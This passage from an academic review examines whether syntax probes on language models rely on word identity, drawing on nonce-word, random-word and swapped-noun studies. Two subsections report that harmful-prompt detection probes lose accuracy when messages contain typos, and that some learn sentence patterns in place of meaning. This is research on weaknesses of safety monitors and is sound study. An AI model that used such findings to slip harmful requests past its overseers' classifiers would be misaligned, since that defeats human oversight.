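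Removing the semantic centroid left syntactic similarity largely intact, and removing another sentence's semantic centroid had about the same effect. Removing the syntax centroid clearly reduced the similarity between paraphrases, especially in the middle layers, and reduced it more than removing a randomly chosen syntax centroid did. Acevedo and colleagues suggest that this asymmetry arises because a sentence can keep its grammatical structure without its meaning, but part of its meaning depends on that structure, for example on where each noun stands relative to the verb.

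They then tested two probes on DeepSeek-V3. One is a linear classifier that identifies a sentence's part-of-speech pattern. The other searches all the paraphrases for the three vectors most similar to the sentence's own, and counts as correct if the right paraphrase is among them. The scores are for the best layer:

| Removed from the sentence's vector | Pattern identified | Paraphrase found |
|---|---|---|
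| Nothing | 85% | 85% |
| Its semantic centroid | 85% | 66% |
| Its syntax centroid | 10% | 90% |
| Another sentence's semantic centroid | 85% | 83% |
| Another pattern's syntax centroid | 81% | 85% |

These probes don't show the same asymmetry. Removing meaning again had no effect on syntax, but removing syntax made paraphrases slightly easier to find instead of harder. Paraphrase scores also rose in two smaller models, by one point in Qwen2-7B and nine points in Gemma3-12B. These are single runs, so the small gains may not mean much. A gain does make sense, though, because Acevedo and colleagues asked for paraphrases with a different structure from the original, so removing syntax removes a difference between the two sentences. Whether meaning depends on syntax in these vectors therefore seems to vary with how one measures it.

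The finding that syntax remains after meaning is removed is more consistent and more relevant to word identity. But averaging removes only what differs between the words in a given position, so it keeps whatever they have in common. "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush" have the same pattern, and both also have a living subject and end with a place. If most sentences with that pattern share these features, the syntax centroid contains them as a lexical confound alongside the grammar.

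The centroid also keeps function words. Sentences that match the pattern of "We must carefully observe the rules" begin with a pronoun and a modal verb, and there are few of either. A classifier could recognise the pattern largely from these words without detecting how they are connected.

The fall from 85% to 10% also calls for some caution, because Acevedo and colleagues trained the classifier on intact vectors and then removed the directions it probably relied on most. A classifier trained on the altered vectors might recover some of the loss.

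### Small effects beside large falls

These effects look tiny next to the 15.4 points that probes lost on invented words in 2021, and smaller than most of the losses on the random-word treebanks. The studies differ in so many ways that the numbers can't settle whether larger models depend less on word meaning:

| Study | What the probe predicts | Models | How the words are unusual | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
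| Maudslay and Cotterell | Links between words | BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa | Invented words in natural sentences | 15.4 points lower |
| The random-word treebanks | Labelled links | Multilingual BERT, mGPT | Random real words in natural sentences | 3.1 to 13.5 points lower |
| Diego-Simón and colleagues | Links between words | Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B, BERT-large | Surprising words in natural sentences | Little or none |
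| Li and Kim | Grammatical or not | 25 models, up to 14 billion parameters | Broken selectional restrictions in generated sentences | 1.06 points lower |
| Wang and colleagues | Grammatical or not | Six models, one to nine billion parameters | Implausible events in short sentences | Probe less sensitive than string probability |
| Acevedo and colleagues | Part-of-speech pattern | DeepSeek-V3 | Ordinary words, with meaning removed from the vector | None |

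The most important difference is the task. When a probe has to find the object of "chopped", the word "onion" is a clue that replacing it removes. In most grammaticality tests, the two sentences of a pair have nearly the same content words, so those words don't show which sentence is correct. For example, "book", "chair" and "blue" appear in both sentences about the book on the chair. Replacing such words with implausible ones therefore removes very little that could have helped the probe.

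Li and Kim's test therefore measures instead whether strange combinations of words disturb the model so much that a probe can no longer read its activations. They don't seem to, at least when the words are real. This weakens one explanation for the older results, that models process nonsense badly, and makes it more likely that the dependency probes lost accuracy because they lost clues. The result is weaker evidence about invented words, which a tokenizer breaks into pieces.

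Model size is a less convincing explanation for the small effects. McCoy and Griffiths's networks were much smaller and were trained on only 8.5 million words, yet they scored only one or two points lower on the implausible version of SCaMP. The comparison is loose because their study tested the networks' predictions and didn't use a probe, but it suggests that the drop on this benchmark can be small even without a large model.

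The scores are also on different scales. A grammaticality probe that scores 66.6% can lose only 16.6 points before it reaches chance, while a dependency probe starts much further above its floor. The sentences differ too. Those in the dependency studies come from real websites and can be long and complicated, while Acevedo and colleagues' have at most ten words and SCaMP's come from the same templates in both versions.

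A cleaner comparison would take little new work. Diego-Simón and colleagues used the same treebank and one of the same probes as Maudslay and Cotterell, and they tested BERT-large alongside two newer models. Running the Jabberwocky sentences through all three models would show whether probe performance drops less for the newer ones. Li and Kim plan to test their grammaticality probes on sentences with invented words.

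## What each design holds constant and how far it leaves normal text

Invented words, random words and swapped nouns each remove a different clue and make a sentence strange in a different way, so a low score is hard to interpret. If a probe does worse on "The prunk smeaved the glorb" than on "The chef chopped the onion", it may have lost clues it depended on, or the probe or the model may work less well on strange sentences. A few experiments help to separate these explanations, though none does so completely.

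### The designs side by side

The table includes reversible sentences, in which either noun could plausibly act on the other. The percentages for random words are the shares of sentences that human raters accepted as grammatical.

| | Invented words | Random real words | Swapped subject and object | Reversible sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | The prunk smeaved the glorb | The carpet forgave the ladder | The onion chopped the chef | The author saved the lawyer |
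| Same words kept | Mainly function words | Mainly function words | All | All |
| Usual company of words kept | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Plausible event | Impossible to say | Seldom | Often not | Yes |
| Grammar assured | Largely, since an invented verb has no habits to violate | 0–36% with the 2018 recipe, 73–87% with SPUD | Mostly, with some slips | Yes, if people write them |
| Normal tokenization | No | Nearly always | Yes | Yes |
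| What researchers can test | Whole trees | Whole trees | Subject and object, in clauses with two suitable nouns | Who did what to whom, including in passives |

Replacing words is the most versatile method because it works on any sentence in a treebank, so researchers can score a probe on every link in the tree. Swapping the subject and object requires a clause in which both are nouns and agree in number. Mahowald and colleagues found pronouns in 85% of their English clauses, so most clauses can't be used for swapping.

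The swap also suits only questions whose right answer it reverses, such as which noun is the subject. For these, no rule based on the words alone can beat 50%. But an unlabelled tree stays the same after the swap, so a probe that links "chef" to "chopped" because cooks chop things is right both times.

One could also swap other words, such as adjectives. If "The tired chef chopped the fresh onion" becomes "The fresh chef chopped the tired onion", a probe that links "fresh" to "onion" because the two words often occur together will be wrong.

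Other languages complicate the swap further. Papadimitriou and colleagues mention differential object marking, in which a language adds a marker to objects that are unusual. Spanish, for example, normally puts "a" before an object that is a person. Swapping the nouns in "El chef cortó la cebolla" (the chef cut the onion) makes "chef" the object without adding the "a" it would then need.

The main weakness of random words is that they often make a sentence ungrammatical. The raters for *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* accepted nearly all of the original sentences, so the many rejections in the table come from the replacements rather than from unusually strict raters.

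All the designs preserve the length of a sentence and the positions of its nouns and verbs. Maudslay and Cotterell's Majority baseline shows how much a method can achieve with sentence length alone. They also warn that a single average can hide mistakes on a few hard links when most links are easy, which applies equally to controlled and natural sentences.

### Three meanings of "in-distribution"

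Papadimitriou and colleagues call their swapped sentences in-distribution, but the term can mean at least three things:

- The sentence resembles the text that the model learned from.
- The activations resemble the examples that the probe learned from.
- The words normally occur together.

Only the reversible sentences are normal text for the model. Invented words combine familiar pieces in unfamiliar ways, and models assign most random-word sentences a lower probability than the originals. Swapped sentences are often abnormal too. For example, models tend to assign "The laptop bought the teacher" a lower probability than the original. Papadimitriou and colleagues themselves call "The onion chopped the chef" rare and its meaning absurd.

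Whether the test activations resemble those the probe was trained on depends on how the researcher trained the probe. The main experiments with invented words, SPUD and swapped nouns all used probes trained on natural text, so their test activations differed somewhat from the training activations. Chronis and colleagues found direct evidence of this for swapped nouns, since they could often tell from BERT's vectors whether a noun came from an original or a swapped sentence. Test activations can also differ from training activations with reversible sentences, even though these are normal text, because Denning and colleagues tested their classifiers on structures missing from the training data.

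The claim about swapped sentences is right in the remaining sense, that the words normally occur together, since the nouns and verb come from a sentence somebody wrote. Papadimitriou and colleagues probably meant it this way. They also point out that a noun in an unusual role needn't make a sentence absurd. For example, "The onion made the chef cry" makes sense even though the onion is the subject.

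Keeping words that usually occur together helps to show that a change in word order alone changes the activations. But a control for a probe that recovers trees should remove these familiar combinations, because the probe can use them as clues. Removing them produces combinations that the model has rarely or never seen, so some departure from normal text is unavoidable.

### Four scores instead of two

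A probe trained on ordinary text can do worse on a controlled sentence for three reasons. The words may no longer provide clues to the syntax. The probe may rely on directions in the activations that work only for ordinary sentences, while other directions still encode the syntax. Or the model may have processed the strange sentence badly, so no probe could recover the syntax as well as before.

Training a second probe on controlled sentences helps to separate these causes. Suppose researchers train and test on both kinds of sentence and get the following percentages of correct links. All four numbers are invented:

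| Probe trained on | Tested on natural sentences | Tested on controlled sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Natural sentences | 85 | 65 |
| Controlled sentences | 78 | 75 |

The invented-word and SPUD studies report only the top row, which here shows a fall of 20 points. Training a new probe on controlled sentences raises the score on them from 65 to 75. So 10 of the 20 points came from how the first probe was trained, since another probe of the same kind could extract the information from the activations. The table doesn't show whether the first probe failed to extract it because it depended on word clues or because the activations had shifted.

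The other 10 points, from 85 to 75, remain even when the training and test sentences match. Write c for the value of the word clues in natural sentences and d for the damage to the activations of controlled ones. A third quantity, t, is the cost of applying a probe trained on controlled sentences to natural ones, which it has never seen. If these effects simply add up, then

85 − 75 = c + d = 10

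78 − 75 = d − t = 3

85 − 78 = c + t = 7

Since t can't be less than zero, d is at least 3 and c is at most 7. The four scores therefore set limits on how much each cause contributed but don't give exact amounts.

Even these limits assume that the probe trained on controlled sentences learned no word clues, which neither SPUD's replacements nor a small set of invented words can guarantee. Besides the effect of disturbed activations, d includes any points lost on sentences that the replacements made ungrammatical or ambiguous.

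### Three of the four scores for real models

Arps and colleagues (2022) trained probes on RoBERTa to name the smallest phrase that contains two given words. A probe trained and tested on ordinary text was right 84.4% of the time. A probe trained on text with two thirds of its words replaced scored 78.6% on ordinary text and 73.7% on more of the altered text. They didn't test the ordinary probe on altered text.

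The second probe was trained on altered text but scored higher on intact text, so poor transfer can't explain its lower score on the altered text. The equations would give a d of at least 4.9 points and a c of at most 5.8. But a third of the words were unchanged, and the replacements had to fit their places in the tree, so the probe could still have learned clues from particular words that worked better on intact text. Many of the altered sentences were also ungrammatical.

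Their copy of BERT with random weights never learned what normal text looks like, so strange text can't disturb it the way it might disturb a trained model. On whole trees, the copy's score fell by most of the amount that RoBERTa's did, which suggests that the strangeness of the text didn't cause most of RoBERTa's loss. The phrase task suggests that strangeness matters more. With probes trained on altered text, BERT scored 3.6 points lower on altered text than on ordinary text, while the random copy scored only 0.6 points lower. But the random copy scored just 49% on that task, so its score had less room to fall.

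Kasai and Frank's parser scores are the closest to a complete set of four, but they come from retraining a whole parser rather than just a probe.

### Learning structure from rewritten sentences

In *Unsupervised Distillation of Syntactic Information from Contextualized Word Representations*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) looked for a linear map that keeps the structural information in a word's vector and discards information about which word it is. They trained the map on altered sentences and tested it on natural ones. They used no syntactic labels in training, so their method isn't a probe in the usual sense.

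BERT rewrote each of 150,000 Wikipedia sentences six times. Content words were hidden one at a time, from left to right, and each was replaced with one of BERT's 30 best guesses of the same part of speech before the next was hidden. For example, "When a train ticket is purchased, a contract is established" became "When a winning vehicle is obtained, a competition is introduced". Words in the same position across the versions of a sentence should have the same function.

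The map reduces ELMo's 2,048 numbers per word to 75. In training, Ravfogel and colleagues took two words from one sentence, applied the map to both and subtracted one result from the other. Call this difference A. They did the same with the words in the same two places in a rewritten version, which gives P, and with two words from an unrelated group, which gives N. For N they picked the most misleading pair available, the one closest to A. Training reduces

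loss = e^d(A,P) / (e^d(A,P) + e^d(A,N))

where d is one minus the cosine similarity. If P is 0.2 from A and N is 0.9 from it, the loss is 0.33. If the distances are the other way round, the loss is 0.67. The map therefore improves by bringing pairs with the same structure together and pushing apart pairs that merely look alike.

For the test they used 400,000 words from unaltered Wikipedia sentences. They found the nearest neighbour of each word's vector, before and after applying the map, and checked what the two words had in common:

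| Nearest neighbour has the same | ELMo's own vectors | After the map |
|---|---|---|
| Word | 73.6% | 28.4% |
| Dependency relation to its head | 58.0% | 69.9% |
| Relation between its head and the head's own head | 47.3% | 60.3% |
| Complete path to the top of the phrase tree | 16.6% | 25.3% |

Before the map was applied, for instance, the closest match to "projectile" in one sentence was "projectile" in another. Afterwards, the closest match was "weapon", used as a subject in much the same way. A map trained on ELMo with random weights matched the dependency relation only 46.1% of the time, so the training method alone doesn't produce the improvement.

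The scores for ELMo's own vectors also show how word identity can be mistaken for syntax. If a word nearly always has the same function, another occurrence of that word will usually have the same function too. Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the test on the parts of speech whose functions vary most. The match on dependency relations fell from 58.0% to 50.9% for ELMo's vectors, but only from 69.9% to 67.1% for the mapped vectors.

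They also trained a parser on 50 to 500 annotated sentences. It did better with the 75 mapped numbers than with all of ELMo's, and the advantage was greatest with the fewest sentences.

So structure learned from altered sentences does carry over to natural text. Ravfogel and colleagues didn't test whether it also carries over to nonsense. Their rewritten sentences are much closer to normal text than random ones, because BERT's replacement words suit the context. For example, "Shapley participated in the 'great debate'" became "Khan joined in the 'silent discussion'", where the subject is still a person. The map is trained to keep whatever words in the same position have in common, so it may well have kept animacy along with syntax.

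### How far strange sentences disturb a model

If strange input disturbs models, different models might agree less about it. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, from October 2026, measured this agreement for 16 models, from BERT and GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. For each model, the researchers averaged the activations for each sentence, measured the distance between every pair of sentences, and ranked these distances. They then correlated the rankings of two models. A correlation of 1 would mean that the models agree completely about which sentences are more alike.

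One study used 750 sentences in several versions. Agreement was highest on the natural ones. The correlation was about 0.48 when an invented word replaced a single noun, verb or adjective. It was 0.38 for lists of the sentences' content words in random order, 0.34 for Jabberwocky sentences, and 0.31 for lists of invented words.

Jabberwocky sentences keep the grammar that the word lists lack, yet agreement between models was slightly lower for them than for the lists. Invented words may seriously disrupt the models' processing, but the lower agreement could also arise because Jabberwocky sentences have hardly any topic. Natural sentences differ in topic, and models can easily match in placing two sentences about cooking closer to each other than to one about tax. Without such differences in meaning, agreement could fall even if every model processes the grammar normally.

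The advantage of natural sentences was larger in later layers than in the first, so the unfamiliar words themselves don't account for all of it. Some of it develops as the models combine words. But the study averaged over the whole sentence, while a dependency probe uses the vectors of individual words, so the result is limited evidence about probes. The study also had no grammatical sentences made of random real words, so it gives no figure for nonsense like SPUD's.

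In a separate test of exchanged roles, the researchers compared one model's distances between original sentences with another model's distances between original and altered sentences. Changing "The president advised the doctor" to "The doctor advised the president" barely changed the agreement between the two sets of distances. Adding or removing a negation, as in "Nobody is riding the bicycle" against "A person is riding the bicycle", lowered the agreement from 0.43 to 0.18.

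This is mildly reassuring about swaps, which evidently don't disrupt the models. But the averaged vectors may also contain very little information about who did what, as Denning and colleagues found for other sentence vectors. Presidents and doctors can advise each other, so the result doesn't extend to implausible swaps, such as onions chopping chefs.

*Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* raises the same worry about individual neurons. It identifies neurons that seem to serve grammars based on sentence structure, and uses Jabberwocky sentences because those neurons might respond only to familiar language.

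### A typo can defeat a probe

David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) give more direct evidence in *Latent Undertow* that a probe can fail on harmless changes. They studied ordinary typing mistakes, such as hitting a neighbouring key, in three models with roughly four to eight billion parameters. One typo rotated the activation vector at that position by 43° to 56° on average and left its length about the same. A rotation of that size moves the end of the vector by 73% to 94% of the vector's length. The effect fell to less than 15% of its original size within about ten tokens.

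They then trained a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B to detect malicious prompts, using the vector at the end of the user's message. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the probe caught 97.4% of malicious ones, but only 85.4% when each message had about three small typing errors. When David and colleagues had a language model compare each clean prompt with its altered version, it judged the intent to be the same in 94.6% of pairs.

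Most of this loss was avoidable. Training the probe on messages with typos reduced it from 12.0 points to 3.7. Adding a short fixed text after the message and probing the activations there reduced it to 0.6. The information was still in the model, but the original probe read activations from the wrong place.

A syntax probe can't use that last remedy, because it needs the vector for "smeaved" to find that word's head. Jabberwocky sentences also contain strange words throughout, so they are more like a message with a typo in every second word. David and colleagues found that a probe that averaged the last 16 positions lost 0.9 points on messages with a few typos, but 4.5 points on messages with a typo in every second word.

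The analogy has limits. Some of the rotation occurs because a different token is in that position, just as "chef" and "carpet" have different vectors. A rotation also doesn't affect a structural probe if it changes only directions that the matrix B maps to zero. Finally, David and colleagues measured rotation only with typos that left the number of tokens unchanged, so they didn't measure the effect of splitting a word into pieces.

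Other probes for harmful input show the same ambiguity. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained classifiers that were over 98% accurate on familiar data but caught almost none of the harmful prompts in some unfamiliar collections. To find out why, it replaced the harmful words and kept the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged most of the harmless versions. Rephrasing those versions largely restored accuracy.

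This is the Jabberwocky problem in reverse, since a probe meant to detect meaning had learned sentence patterns instead. The models may still represent harmfulness, and a probe with better training data might have found it.

### Information that a model encodes but doesn't use

If a probe passes all of these tests, the activations contain syntactic information that doesn't depend on particular words. The model might still not use that information when predicting text, and no choice of test sentences can settle whether it does.

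In *Encoded but Not Decoded*, Lu, Wang and Huang (2026) tested models and linear probes on the same choice between two people. In "John told Mary to leave", Mary is the one who should leave, but in "John promised Mary to leave", it's John, even though Mary is closer to "leave". They wrote 48 such items in English, Chinese and German, split evenly between the two kinds.

On items with verbs like "promised", Qwen3-14B picked the right paraphrase in 14 of 24 cases, barely better than guessing. A probe on its activations identified the right person in all 24. On items with verbs like "told", where the nearest noun is the right answer, the model got 23 of 24 right. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the information but relies on a shortcut when it answers.

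The perfect score is somewhat inflated, because it is the best result over all layers and several combinations of words, on very few items. Word identity is also a problem here, because the first verb alone determines the answer. A probe could succeed on verbs it had seen in training just by detecting which of them was nearby.

In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of syntax probe on 32 models with up to eight billion parameters. Before training the probes, they subtracted each word's static embedding from its later vectors to reduce the influence of word identity. They then checked whether models with better probe scores also did better on *BLiMP*, a benchmark that pairs grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones.

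The probes' scores did not detectably predict accuracy on *BLiMP*. The structural probe's scores accounted for about 5% of the variation in accuracy, which was not statistically significant, and a probe that also predicts the direction of each link had no predictive value. Only one of 13 grammatical phenomena, the agreement of words like "himself" with the noun they refer to, was significantly related to any of the syntactic probes. Agarwal and colleagues distrust even that result, because a control probe was also significantly related to one grammatical task, irregular verb forms. They had trained that probe to predict how similar two words are in static embeddings, not to predict syntax.

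Averages over whole trees might hide a relation between the probe's errors and the model's, since most links have no bearing on a given error. For four of the hardest sets in the benchmark, Agarwal and colleagues therefore looked only at the link that should matter, such as the link between a verb and its subject in a test of agreement. In three of those sets, for most models, the probe was right and the model wrong, or the reverse, in 40% to 60% of cases. If each were right half the time, independently of the other, this would happen in 50% of cases.

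The study shows that a good probe score is a poor guide to how well a model will handle grammar, but it doesn't prove that models ignore the trees that probes find. With only 32 models, it could easily have missed a modest relation between the two. *BLiMP* is also an imperfect measure of whether models use those trees, because a model can assign the grammatical sentence a higher probability for reasons unrelated to the link in question.

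To show that a model uses the information a probe finds, researchers have to change the activations the probe relies on and see whether the model's predictions change accordingly. Agarwal and colleagues did not run such an experiment. They cite one from 2021 in which predictions changed as expected in some cases, but not reliably across models or probes.
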